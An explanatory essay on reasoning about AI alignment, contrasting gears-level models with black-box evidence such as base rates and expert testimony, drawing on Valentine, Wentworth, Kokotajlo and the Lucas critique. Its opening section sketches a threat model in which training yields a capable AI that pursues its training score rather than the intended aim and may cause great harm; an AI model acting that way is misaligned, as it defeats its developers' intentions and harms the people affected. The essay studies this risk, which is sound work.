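# Gears-level models and black-box evidence in reasoning about AI alignment

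## Two kinds of reason for a belief about AI risk

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the aims their developers intend, and the field of research on that problem. Much of the worry in the field rests on the claim that if developers train AI systems much more capable than today's by similar methods, those systems will pursue unintended aims and cause a catastrophe. Informed people disagree enormously about such claims. In a public debate on AI risk, the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of doom above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball put it below 0.1%.

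Nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and nobody can yet study the systems that would cause one. Misbehaviour by present systems is relevant to whether such a catastrophe will happen, but isn't an example of it. So everyone's opinion about the risk rests on indirect grounds, and much of the disagreement is about which of those grounds should count.

A gears-level model is one such ground. It explains a thing by parts that constrain one another, so that changing one part forces changes elsewhere, and someone could prove it wrong by looking inside the thing. A rough model for the claim above starts with developers repeatedly adjusting a system until its outputs score well on some measure. The adjustment keeps whatever internal aims produce good scores, and several different aims may produce the same scores during training. A much more capable system will have options that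 never came up in training, and when it does, a system that aims at the score will act differently from one that aims at what the score was meant to measure. The system that aims at the score may do great harm. This model could easily be wrong, but a person who rejects its conclusion has to say which step fails, and a researcher who could read a system's aims from its internals could test the second step directly.

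Black-box evidence supports a belief without explaining how the system works. It includes base rates, trends, observed behaviour and other people's judgement. For example, someone might argue that people have often predicted the end of civilisation and been wrong, so the prediction about AI is probably wrong too. Someone else might become more worried because many of the people who build AI systems are worried.

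### Credence, base rates and likelihood ratios

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under a rival.

An invented case shows how they fit together. A company has trained 100 models, and inspectors later found a hidden fault in 10 of them. An engineer who knows only that the company has just trained another model should start with a credence of 10% that it has the fault, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then runs a test. On the earlier models the test raised an alarm for 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The alarm sounds, and she multiplies her odds by the ratio:

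1/9 × 4 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 correspond to a credence of 4/13, or about 31%. Counting gives the same answer. The test would flag 8 of the 10 faulty models and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so 8 of the 26 flagged models, or about 31%, would be faulty. The alarm has roughly tripled her credence that the model is faulty, but the model is still more likely to be sound.

The engineer never needed to know what the fault was or why the test detects it, because the 100 earlier models gave her both numbers. The claim about advanced AI has no such record. There is no list of earlier civilisations that built systems like these, so there is no obvious base rate. Past cases can't supply the likelihood ratio either, so people get it from a model of how these systems work, whether or not they notice that they have one. Suppose that present systems mostly do as their developers ask. Someone who accepts the sketch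 above may think this almost as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, since the aims diverge only later. For that person the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the good behaviour is hardly evidence either way. Someone who thinks that aims learned in training carry over to new situations will count the same behaviour as strong evidence against the claim.

In October 2005, two people who went on to shape the debate over AI risk argued on a futurist mailing list about whether some looser reference class could stand in for the missing one. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, wanted to forecast when AI would arrive using an "outside view", based on comparable cases, rather than an "inside view", based on the details of the case. He proposed collecting every past prediction of an event that the predictor had called unlike anything before. One could then count how many of the events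 happened, and how soon, and refine the estimate with a regression on other features of the predictions.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) replied that a class invented after someone has posed the question will lean towards the answer its inventor already has in mind. He asked why the forecaster should choose that class over predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists the instances, so whoever collects them must also decide what counts as one. He kept the term "outside view" for cases where a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. He thought there was no such view for the arrival of AI.

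When Hanson made the proposal, he wrote that a determined person can bias any analysis, but that comparison with other cases may still be useful, or better than the alternatives. Yudkowsky agreed that any analysis can be biased but did not think this excused inviting bias. Hanson has a point, since someone who argues from a mechanism also has plenty of freedom to bias the result. Yudkowsky's objection would also lose much of its force if someone fixed the class and the rules for counting before looking at any results, but Hanson had only proposed the count, not carried it out. At the time, Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was lost, and he offered no model in place of the missing base rate.

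### Where "gears-level" came from

The term "gears-level" grew out of a dispute about Harry Potter fan fiction. In 2010 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that he hoped would give readers the experience of thinking rationally. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hero Licensing*, presents the objections to this plan in an imaginary dialogue. A character called Pat Modesto asks how the average story with a rational character affects its readers' skills, and brings up the research on reference class forecasting. Yudkowsky's 2010 self replies that most authors give a "genius" character surface features, such as a gift for languages, and never work out how such a person would make decisions. He thinks he knows what they do wrong and how to do it better.

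A masked visitor from 2014 then reports that the book has more reviews than any of the roughly half a million other Harry Potter stories on its site. It also has 15 million page views, and volunteers have translated it into many languages. The 2010 character puts the chance of an outcome at least that good at about 10%. Pat puts it at 0.1% and calls even that extremely generous.

The novel did succeed, which favours a forecaster who gave that outcome 10% over one who gave it 0.1% by a likelihood ratio of 100. But Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the dialogue, mostly in 2014, when he knew the result, and the visitor himself mentions the danger of hindsight bias. The ratio would be impressive if two people had written the numbers down in 2010. If the novel had failed, an equally confident author would have had little reason to write the dialogue. So the story illustrates a way of reasoning but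 is very weak evidence that the reasoning works.

Valentine, who taught at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, wanted to explain what Yudkowsky's confidence had rested on. After reading a draft chapter on the subject, he asked what sort of understanding lets a person resist social pressure when other people are wrong but not when they are right.

His answer began as a short class built around drawings of a box with gears inside, and he published it on the forum LessWrong in 2017 as *Gears in Understanding*. While the box is shut, a report from someone called Joe that the last gear will turn clockwise is decent evidence that it will, and the evidence gets stronger if more people look inside and agree with him. Once the box is open, an observer can follow the gears from one end to the other. If the observer concludes that the last gear will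 turn anticlockwise, then either the observer has misunderstood the gears or Joe is wrong, no matter how many people agree with Joe. Their agreement is still evidence, but the observer can now also keep checking the gears directly.

LessWrong's reference page *gears level* gives three tests for how gears-level a model is. It also includes Valentine's caution that the tests do not define the property. He acknowledged that he had no exact definition.

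### What "outside view" came to mean

While the term "gears-level" was spreading, people were using "outside view", the phrase it was a response to, more loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, had urged people to take the outside view far more often than comes naturally, but two years later he asked them to stop using the phrase. His essay *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), which the Center on Long-Term Risk published, begins with a remark about an "AGI takeoff", the rapid rise of an AI with general, human-level abilities. The speaker said that since nobody has ever seen a takeoff, any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because an outside view would need past takeoffs to draw on. One reader defended the speaker, arguing that without past takeoffs, people lack trustworthy models even more than they lack comparable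 cases. Much of the argument over AI risk depends on which of them is right.

As far as Kokotajlo could tell, the phrase originally meant reference class forecasting and little else. In a 1993 paper Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had described a forecast that ignores the details of a project and looks at the statistics of similar ones. By 2021 he had heard people apply "outside view" to all of these:

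- reference class forecasting itself
- trend extrapolation, such as dating advanced AI by continuing the curve of gross world product
- an average of several methods, with weights that come from intuition
- a correction for some bias, in oneself or in one's community
- deference to a large group, through expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrust of a claim because it sounds weird
- a "prior", even one that comes from raw intuition
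- Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, which estimates when AI will reach a transformative level from the computation needed to train it

People used "inside view" for a list that was just as mixed:

- a gears-level model
- any model at all
- deference to a few trusted people
- an intuition that comes from imagining the situation in detail
- trend extrapolation together with an argument for choosing that trend
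- expertise in the subject
- Cotra's model again

Cotra's model is on both lists because people use the labels relatively. It looks like an inside view compared with an extrapolation of economic growth, but like an outside view compared with taking the word of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. People also use the labels in ways the lists don't cover. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, also contrasts opinions people reach alone with opinions that allow for other people's disagreement, and first-person perspectives with third-person ones.

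The vagueness matters because these methods are not equally good. Kokotajlo argues that reference class forecasting has earned a good reputation, and that people credit other methods with that reputation when they haven't earned it. Bias correction is his clearest example. Someone notices that their community attracts people who expect AI soon, and moves their own forecast later "in accordance with the outside view". They choose the size of the adjustment by intuition and ignore every other bias that might push the opposite way. The original research instead recommended correcting a bias by consulting a reference class. When he asked people what they based "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" on, some had a reference class and a dataset, while others only had the feeling that the idea was strange.

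Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes, but he based this on a hazy memory of hundreds of conversations, and one reader replied that the people he talked to usually made clear which outside view they meant. The criticism doesn't depend on the percentage, because trials showing that people forecast well from the frequency of similar events are not evidence about how well people forecast when they adjust a number by feel.

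Several readers accepted the complaint but still wanted to keep the words. In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, one reader argued that the lists mark a real difference. Using the methods on the first list means looking for patterns and treating them as evidence, while using those on the second means looking at mechanisms and thinking about causes. This commenter found the labels useful for keeping track of what an argument is meant to do, and did not take "outside" to mean "scientifically proven". A reviewer added that people constantly misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", and nobody proposes giving those words up. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice, to think about what one means and consider saying that instead, very sensible, but he stood by his own version. He granted that the items on each list might have something in common, but he had seen no good evidence that this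 mattered for how far to trust them.

These positions are compatible. It is fair and useful to ask whether an argument contains a mechanism, but the answer alone doesn't establish how reliable the argument is. Classifying the items this way also works better than using the old labels. Deference to a few trusted people now belongs with the expert surveys, because both are testimony and neither includes an account of how AI works. Imagining a situation in detail doesn't count as providing a mechanism unless the details constrain one another.

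Even distrust of weird claims can be reasonable by this standard. Another reader imagined a stranger handing out leaflets which claim that the government has a cancer treatment based on entangled particles and that politicians are hoarding it. Almost all claims that weird on such leaflets are false, and this rough reference class lets a person dismiss the claim without knowing any physics. To dismiss the claim about AI in the same way, a person would have to show that it belongs in the same class, which takes more than pointing out that it sounds like science fiction.

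## What makes a model gears-level

In Valentine's example, a box hides all but the first and last gears in a row. Someone turns the first gear anticlockwise. While the box is shut, an observer can expect the last gear to rotate steadily but can't tell which way. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the last gear's direction will show whether the row has an odd or even number of gears, but almost nothing else about the inside.

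Suppose the observer opens the box and finds five gears. If the first turns anticlockwise, the others must turn clockwise, anticlockwise, clockwise and anticlockwise. In *Gears in Understanding*, Valentine describes the variables in the observer's model as now "deterministically interconnected", and he gives three tests for this property.

### The three tests

One test of a gears-level model is what else a person would learn if a prediction failed. If the fifth gear turns clockwise, contrary to the observer's prediction, the model must be wrong in one of a limited number of ways. For example, Valentine suggests that the second gear might sit on a vertical track and slide upwards instead of rotating. The observer can check for this, whereas someone whose model was that gears work in mysterious ways would have nothing specific to check.

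A commenter took this test to mean only that a model should make predictions about things people care about. Valentine replied with an example in nonsense words. Suppose someone claims that all blergs are fizzles. Finding a blerg that isn't a fizzle refutes the claim but teaches nothing more. Now suppose the claim is that all blergs eat snargles, and that anything that eats snargles becomes a fizzle. The same discovery shows that either some blergs don't eat snargles or some snargle-eaters don't become fizzles, even if nobody can observe a snargle. Both versions predict that all blergs are fizzles, but only the second narrows down where the error is.

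Another test is whether one variable could have a different value while the model stayed true. In the open box, the third gear can't turn clockwise while it meshes with two neighbours that also turn clockwise. People can fail this test without noticing. For example, a spinning gyroscope supported at only one end circles around the support instead of falling. This follows from Newton's laws, but most people find it bizarre and can imagine a world with exactly the same physics in which the gyroscope falls. They are missing a connection between laws they accept and behaviour they have seen.

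The remaining test is whether someone who forgot one value could work it out from the others. To a stranger, it is an isolated fact that Valentine's mother likes learning about history, so a stranger who forgot it could only guess. Valentine could make a good guess from what else he knows about her. If he learned that she disliked history, he would also start to doubt his explanation of why she likes working with herbs.

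The last two tests overlap. If the other gears determine which way the third one turns, its direction can't differ while theirs stay the same, and anyone who forgets it can work it out from them. When a reader suggested that one of the tests was redundant, Valentine agreed that it might be, but he sometimes finds one easier to apply and sometimes the other.

### The pupil who carries the 1

To add 25 and 18 on paper, a pupil adds 5 and 8 to get 13, writes down the 3 and carries the 1. The pupil can do this correctly every time without knowing what the 1 stands for. A pupil who doesn't know would explain carrying it by saying that the teacher said to.

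Someone who understands the method knows that the digits stand for tens and ones:

25 + 18 = (20 + 10) + (5 + 8) = 30 + 13 = 40 + 3 = 43

The 1 is a ten that turned up among the ones. Both people get 43, but they do very differently on the tests:

- Suppose they count out 25 tokens and 18 tokens, count them all together and don't get 43. The pupil can only conclude that the method doesn't work for tokens. The other person will be confident that somebody miscounted or slipped in the arithmetic.
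- The pupil can easily imagine that the rule was never to carry and that the method still gave right answers. The other person can't make sense of this.
- If the pupil forgets the rule, it is gone. The other person will notice an extra ten with nowhere to go, and will invent something equivalent to carrying.

Teachers argue whether such a pupil "really understands" addition. Some object that the pupil's reason is social, not mathematical. Others reply that mathematical proof is social too, because mathematicians have to agree on what counts as a proof. Valentine thinks the tests let people describe what the pupil lacks without settling that argument.

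One reader objected that "because you're summing ones and tens separately" only hints at an explanation of why carrying works. He wrote out a long proof, which includes the fact that two digits never sum to more than 18, so the carried digit is never more than 1. Most people who say they understand carrying could not produce this proof. He concluded that whether an explanation has gears depends partly on what the listener can already derive. That seems right, and it means that an engineer can express a gears-level model with the same sentence a journalist uses to repeat someone else's testimony.

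### Predictions about the inside

The pupil and the person who understands make the same predictions about sums. In *Gears vs Behavior*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) built a definition around this kind of case. He imagines a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements, and the best teams combine their entries into one huge statistical model. The model predicts the wheel's rotation very accurately, but it doesn't imply anything about what someone would find if they opened the box.

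According to Wentworth, a gears-level model makes falsifiable predictions about a system's internals, separate from any predictions about its visible behaviour. Such a model could predict all of that behaviour correctly and still turn out to be false when someone looks inside.

He illustrates this with two boxes that behave identically, one with three gears and one with five. Both numbers are odd, so in both boxes the last gear turns the same way as the first. The speeds match too, because the gears in the middle cancel out. Suppose the first gear has 20 teeth and the last has 40. With a 30-tooth gear between them, the middle gear turns at 20/30 of the first gear's speed and the last at 30/40 of that:

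20/30 × 30/40 = 20/40 = 1/2

Two more gears would add two more fractions, and their tooth counts would cancel in the same way. Data on the crank and the wheel could rule out a box with four gears, which would turn the wheel backwards, but no amount of such data could distinguish three gears from five. The three-gear and five-gear models are therefore different models with the same visible predictions. Their predictions would differ if someone opened the box or did something new to it, such as removing the fourth gear.

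This definition doesn't quite match Valentine's tests. The gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It passes two of the tests, because someone who forgets the pressure can calculate it from the other values, and the pressure can't differ while they stay the same. But the law implies nothing about molecules, so it is a black box by Wentworth's definition. It also does badly on Valentine's remaining test, because if a measurement contradicts the law, the law doesn't help explain why. A model with tightly linked variables is therefore not gears-level unless some of those variables describe the inside of the system.

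Visible behaviour can't fully determine what is inside a system, but it can help someone work that out if they already know something about how the system is built. In the mid-19th century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but significant biases. A table of how often each face came up would predict later rolls without describing the dice themselves. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes started from how people make dice. He guessed that the last cut is the hardest to make evenly, which would leave one axis longer or shorter than the other two. He also expected the pips to matter, since a face with more pips has slightly less mass near it. For the white die, a slightly short axis between the 3 and the 4, together with the effect of the pips, accounted for all the bias in Wolf's data. Anyone who found the die could check the length of that axis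 with calipers.

### Why a gear makes a good part

None of this explains why an observer should treat each gear as a part, rather than each pair of gears or each atom. Wentworth's *Anatomy of a Gear* (2020) answers with an idea from probability. Describing how the atoms in a gear are moving takes 3*n* numbers for *n* atoms, since each atom's velocity has three components. But the gear's rotation speed is a low-dimensional summary of the gear, a single number that captures nearly everything about its atoms that helps to predict the other gears.

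In the language of probability, two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once a person knows the third, learning about one gives no further help in predicting the other. An invented example with three variables shows what this means. Three gears stand in a row, and each turns either clockwise or anticlockwise. The joints are worn, so at each joint there is a 10% chance that the next gear turns the wrong way, meaning the same way as its neighbour. The last gear turns the same way as the first if both joints work or if both fail:

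0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A person who sees only the first gear can predict the last one with 82% confidence. A person who sees the middle gear can predict the last with 90% confidence, and also seeing the first gear doesn't change that figure. The first and last gears are conditionally independent given the middle one, because the first affects the last only through the middle.

This makes the model much smaller. A full table for three gears lists eight combinations of directions and needs seven probabilities, since all eight must add up to 1. The chain needs only three numbers, one for the direction of the first gear and one for each joint. For ten gears, the table needs 1,023 numbers and the chain needs ten. If the first gear still helps to predict the last once the middle one is known, the chain is wrong and something else must connect them, perhaps a hidden belt. Wentworth gives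 a similar example with a flywheel, which would make the wheel's motion depend on how someone turned the crank earlier. If the wheel's motion depends only on the crank's present motion, the box probably has no flywheel, or only one too small to matter.

Whether something is a good gear depends on the question. The position, orientation and motion of a hammer are enough to predict where it will go, but not what sound it will make, because the sound depends on how its parts vibrate. Engineers design resistors so that a single number, the resistance, covers almost everything a circuit designer needs to know. Preindustrial iron, by contrast, varied so much in quality between suppliers that a smith had to know how each of them made it or accept inconsistent results, so "the iron supplier" would be a bad gear in a model of his trade.

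Two people can agree on every prediction and still divide a system into different parts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formally studies two reasoners who predict the same observations using different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. It gives conditions under which one reasoner can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's, so the two can translate between their models. Without those conditions, agreement about behaviour doesn't guarantee that the two mean the same thing by their parts.

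### A spectrum or a yes-or-no question

Valentine thinks that models have gears to different degrees. He imagines a spectrum from unconnected facts to a clear set of axioms with well-defined deductions. His model of his mother falls somewhere in between, since it gives him a good idea of her tastes but not of what she is feeling right now.

Wentworth thinks that whether a model is gears-level is a yes-or-no question. A black-box method treats the whole system as one object. The big change comes when someone first divides the system in two and checks that the halves don't influence each other in some hidden way. They can then predict how hitting one half with a hammer will affect the other, even if nobody has ever tried it. Adding more gears refines the model, but on his view it was already gears-level after the first division.

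Every gear is a black box at some depth. Someone who follows the gears around the box normally has no model of the metal, let alone of the quantum mechanics that keeps it solid. In *Is "gears-level" just a synonym for "mechanistic"?*, a 2021 LessWrong discussion, one participant used this against the yes-or-no view. The participant argued that people leave out all that physics and still have what looks like a completely gears-level model of the box, so whether a model is gears-level must somehow depend on which details are relevant. Wentworth accepts that the lowest-level parts of any model are black boxes, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the model still contains information about how this particular system divides into parts.

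Where to stop dividing a system into smaller parts is a practical decision. A commenter on *Anatomy of a Gear* pointed out that an engineer who puts a new type of gear into a rocket engine will simulate the stresses inside the gear, because the engineer can't yet be sure that rotation speed is the only thing about the gear that matters.

We can ask whether a model has any internal structure, and how tightly that structure constrains the answer. The second question is usually more useful for arguments about AI risk, because almost everyone who argues about advanced AI mentions training, goals or incentives, and so would pass a yes-or-no test. Far fewer have connected these things tightly enough that changing a claim about one would force them to change a claim about another.

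### Causal models and mechanisms

Several people in the 2021 discussion wanted a more familiar term, and one proposed "causal". A causal model specifies what would happen if someone intervened. A correlation between two gears only lets us expect that when one turns, the other does too. In the three-gear example, the probabilities would be the same if a hidden motor drove the middle gear, which turned the other two. Someone could test for this by removing the first gear and checking whether the last one still turns.

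Most gears-level models are causal, and Wentworth thinks that causal models are the largest class of statistical models that provide any information about internal gears. But a causal model can be a black box. If a clinical trial shows that a drug cures an illness but nobody knows how, the model "the drug causes recovery" has no parts between the drug and the recovery. A gears-level model can also be non-causal. Another participant in the discussion imagined a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, which would settle a famous open problem in computer science. One person believes the result because the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does, and another because they have read the proof and it seems solid. Only the second person has a gears-level model, but it isn't causal, because mathematical facts don't cause one another. Valentine avoids the word "causal" for a different reason. The pupil who carries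 the 1 might also have a causal model, in which obeying the teacher makes sums come out right, and Valentine found it hard to explain why this shouldn't count without running into philosophical problems.

"Mechanism" is a closer match. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to an end state. One of its examples is how a nerve cell lets in sodium. A spreading electrical change repels positive charges on a coiled part of a protein in the cell's membrane. The coil turns and opens a channel, another part of the protein bends into the channel so that only sodium can pass, and sodium ions flow in. Each step produces the next, so a description that leaves one out has a gap.

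Machamer and colleagues also anticipated much of the argument about depth. Descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in parts that a field accepts as unproblematic, and molecular biologists rarely go below molecules and chemical bonds. If a description still has black boxes that nobody can fill in, they call it a sketch. When a prediction fails, scientists work out which part of the proposed mechanism is at fault and then change it, which is very close to Valentine's test about failed predictions.

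The main difference is that a mechanism is in the world, while having gears is a property of someone's model. The philosophical notion also requires parts that do something, which excludes the proof. That notion has loosened over time, though, and according to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, what remains of the original ideal is explaining things by their causes and by the organised capacities of their parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers who study mechanisms have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for one, so their work can't supply the exact definition Valentine lacked.

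An argument can be rigorous without having gears. Conservation of energy is an excellent reason to dismiss a perpetual-motion machine, but it applies whatever the machine's design, so it doesn't identify which part will fail.

### "Hard to vary" explanations

The physicist David Deutsch holds that good explanations are hard to vary because every part plays a role in the explanation. One reader of Valentine's post found the post's tests remarkably similar to the criteria in Deutsch's *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015). According to the reader, an explanation is bad if it doesn't account for what it should explain, conflicts with the rest of what people know, or could account for anything at all.

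The ideas differ in two ways. Deutsch is judging how good an explanation is, so he cares whether it fits the facts and other good explanations, whereas Valentine deliberately set accuracy aside. The ideas also involve different kinds of rigidity. The five-gear model is internally rigid because no gear can change direction by itself. But if the last gear turns the wrong way, the observer can save most of the model by supposing that one gear is on a track, and if that fails, by supposing something else. So a model can be internally rigid and still easy to patch when evidence goes against it. People who argue from mechanisms about AI need models that are rigid in both ways, and Valentine's tests check only internal rigidity.

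Deutsch links this rigidity to what he calls reach, the ability of a scientific theory to apply far beyond the cases that suggested it. Elton (2020) compares the hard-to-vary principle with more formal principles in deep learning, because AI systems still struggled to extrapolate beyond their training data. A LessWrong post about a talk by Deutsch treats "hard to vary" as just Occam's razor, since a theory with fewer adjustable numbers is harder to adjust. But having few adjustable numbers can't be enough to make a model gears-level, because the gas law has very few and is still a black box.

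### A wrong model can have gears

In *Gears in Understanding*, Valentine compares gears to the sharpness of the lines on a road map. Smudged lines make a map harder to use, but a sharply drawn map can still show roads that don't exist. One of his headings is "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness", and he lists accuracy first among the other qualities of a good model.

Molecular biology has an example of such a map. Biologists in the early 1950s wanted to know how a cell puts the amino acids of a protein in the right order. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that they fit into holes in the DNA double helix. James Watson knew that proteins form near RNA and not directly on DNA, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The bases around each hole gave it a shape, each amino acid fitted a hole of a certain shape, and neighbouring amino acids then bonded into a chain.

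This model does well on all three tests. The order of the bases fixes the shapes of the holes, which fix the order of the amino acids, so none of these can change by itself, and someone who knew the shapes could work out the protein. But the model was wrong. As Machamer and colleagues recount, most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, the structures where proteins form. In 1958 Andrei Belozersky and Andrei Spirin published evidence that this RNA is very similar across species whose DNA is very different. Ribosomes with such similar RNA could hardly have enough differently shaped holes to make these species' different proteins. In the real mechanism, a separate messenger RNA carries the order, and small transfer RNAs deliver the amino acids by bonding to it.

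The model of the holes had gears and was still false, but the gears made it possible to show that it was wrong, and roughly where. A vaguer idea, such as that RNA somehow guides the assembly of proteins, would have survived the evidence of 1958, and it would have been correct. So an argument about AI can have excellent gears and still reach a false conclusion, and someone with a vague hunch can be right. For the same reason, Valentine disliked the pressure he sometimes felt among rationalists not to mention models that are missing gears. He will still buy his mother a book based on a loose model of her taste, and he thinks he should. He only wants people to notice when gears are missing, however much weight they then give to reports from people like Joe.

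### One claim about AI training, vague and sharp

AI researchers sometimes claim that a network learns during training to break the world into parts. As it stands, this claim fails all three tests. If researchers looked inside a network and found no parts, they would learn only that the claim was false or that they had looked in the wrong way. The claim would be equally true whether the network had two parts or two thousand, and whether they were separate or overlapping. Anyone who forgot the number of parts could not work it out again from the claim.

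A sharper version might start with a program whose text depends on three hidden dials, each with three positions. The dials move independently, and nothing in the text ties them together. A network that learns to predict the text has to keep track of how probable each position is. It could track all 27 combinations at once, which takes 26 numbers because the probabilities add up to 1. Or it could track each dial separately, which takes two numbers per dial and six in total. Since the dials are independent, the six numbers lose no information. The claim is that training favours the arrangement with fewer numbers when it loses no information, so researchers who look inside the network should find three separate groups of two numbers.

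These parts constrain one another. Someone who forgets the total can recover it, since 3 × 2 = 6, and can recover the number of dials from the total and the size of each group. If the dials are independent and training favours the arrangement that uses fewer numbers, the network can't be using ten numbers to track them. If researchers found 26, either the dials weren't independent or training doesn't favour the smaller arrangement. They could check whether the dials are independent by reading the program.

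*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports experiments much like this. It derives predictions for both arrangements, including how many groups there should be and how many dimensions each should have. It then compares these predictions with the insides of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on artificial data with a known hidden structure. The networks tracked the factors separately when the factors were conditionally independent. Early in training, they still leaned towards separate tracking when noise or hidden links between the factors made it less accurate. This contradicts the claim that networks separate the factors only when doing so loses no accuracy, and it shows which part of that claim to change. The researchers could make such exact predictions because they knew the hidden structure of their data. Nobody has a list of the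 factors behind human writing, so the sharp claim doesn't yet predict any particular number for a commercial chatbot.

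## The argument that new systems require a mechanism

A gears-level model takes more work than a record of behaviour, and it can be wrong, as the model with the differently shaped holes in RNA was. Some people think that beliefs about advanced AI need one anyway. Their argument has four premises:

1. Future AI systems will differ from the systems people have observed, in ways that matter.
2. A regularity that people learn from behaviour holds only while the mechanism behind it and the conditions around it stay the same.
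3. A correct model of a system's parts carries over to new conditions.
4. People can build a model of advanced AI that is correct enough.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the behaviour of today's systems is a poor guide to later ones, and premises 3 and 4 imply that a better guide is available. A person can accept either pair without the other. Weak evidence from behaviour doesn't make a detailed model trustworthy, and if nobody can build a good enough model, the argument only shows that nobody knows what advanced AI will do.

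### When conditions change

Wentworth's imaginary competition produced a statistical model that predicted how a gearbox's wheel would turn from how its crank turned. *Gears vs Behavior* describes two ways the model could fail. All the data came from people turning the crank by hand, so if someone attaches a motor, the crank will turn faster than it ever did in the data. This is a distribution shift, a change that takes a system outside the conditions in which people observed it. The box may also have a switch on top that disconnects the gears and that nobody has ever thrown. Someone who can see the gears can work out what either change will do. Wentworth accepts that a model without gears can predict very well if data are abundant and no such change occurs.

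Advanced AI could bring both kinds of change. A more capable system will have options that earlier systems never had, which is like attaching the motor. Developers may also change how they build and train it, which is more like throwing the switch.

### The Lucas critique

Wentworth's main historical example is the Phillips curve. The economist A. W. Phillips examined almost a century of data and found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This seemed to mean that governments could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

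Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the trade would disappear when governments tried to make it. One of his models has sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level. If only their own price has risen, it pays to produce more. If all prices have risen together, it doesn't, because the extra money will buy no more than before. Sellers can't tell these cases apart, so they treat an unexpected rise as partly a rise in their own relative price and produce a little more. If they expected the rise, they change nothing. Across all markets, this gives:

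output above normal = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. If the government surprises them with 6%, output rises 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2% above normal. Once people expect 6%, output returns to normal, and the government would need 10% to get the same boost. A statistician with data from before the change would have found a stable relationship between inflation and output, but couldn't have told from the data that it depended on what people expected.

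The number *k* can change too. In Lucas's model it is

*k* = *β* × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

where *β* measures how strongly sellers respond to an apparent rise in their own relative price. The variance *τ*² measures how much prices in single markets vary around the general level, and *σ*² how much the general level varies around what people expected. If both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/2. If an erratic policy raises *σ*² to 3, the fraction falls to 1/4, and each surprise then buys half as much output. Sellers have learned that a price rise is usually just inflation.

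Lucas also considered a tax credit for investment, which firms will hurry to use if they expect it to end soon. He calculated that if the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect it would have if firms thought it was permanent. He expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller ratio.

In the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high for several years, contrary to the Phillips curve. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had already published models based on individuals' expectations, which predicted that the relationship would break down if people came to expect inflation. In Wentworth's account, the Phillips curve was a model without gears, and it failed when the central bank changed its behaviour, as models with gears had predicted.

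Economists dispute that account. According to Sergi, a historian of the debate, Keynesian economists replied that their models' parameters had stayed stable and that adding supply shocks explained the 1970s more simply. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. So the 1970s are not a clean test of it. Lucas showed that a stable regularity can depend on something that a new policy will change, but not how often this happens or how large the effect usually is.

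Lucas praised the results that forecasters got by regularly refitting their models to recent data. He thought his critique mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts but was fundamental for comparing policies. Similarly, the record of one company's AI models may be a good guide to its next model but not to a much more capable one that the company trained differently.

### Findings that survive the change

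In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expects that future systems will often acquire capabilities that nobody designed or intended, simply because developers made them larger. This supports the premise that future systems will differ from current ones in ways that matter. But in the same series of essays, he argues that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far, even across changes like these.

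One phenomenon Steinhardt cites is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and networks have changed a great deal since then. Some can now learn a task from a handful of cases. Yet as far as he knew, every network still had this weakness, and the main partial remedy was the same for all of them. Some measured trends in AI have also continued through changes of method.

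He also points to biology. The phage group, which made many of the founding discoveries of molecular biology, chose to study viruses that infect bacteria. Much of what the group and its successors found in viruses and bacteria also holds for humans, though some biologists had doubted that anything so simple could teach them about complex organisms.

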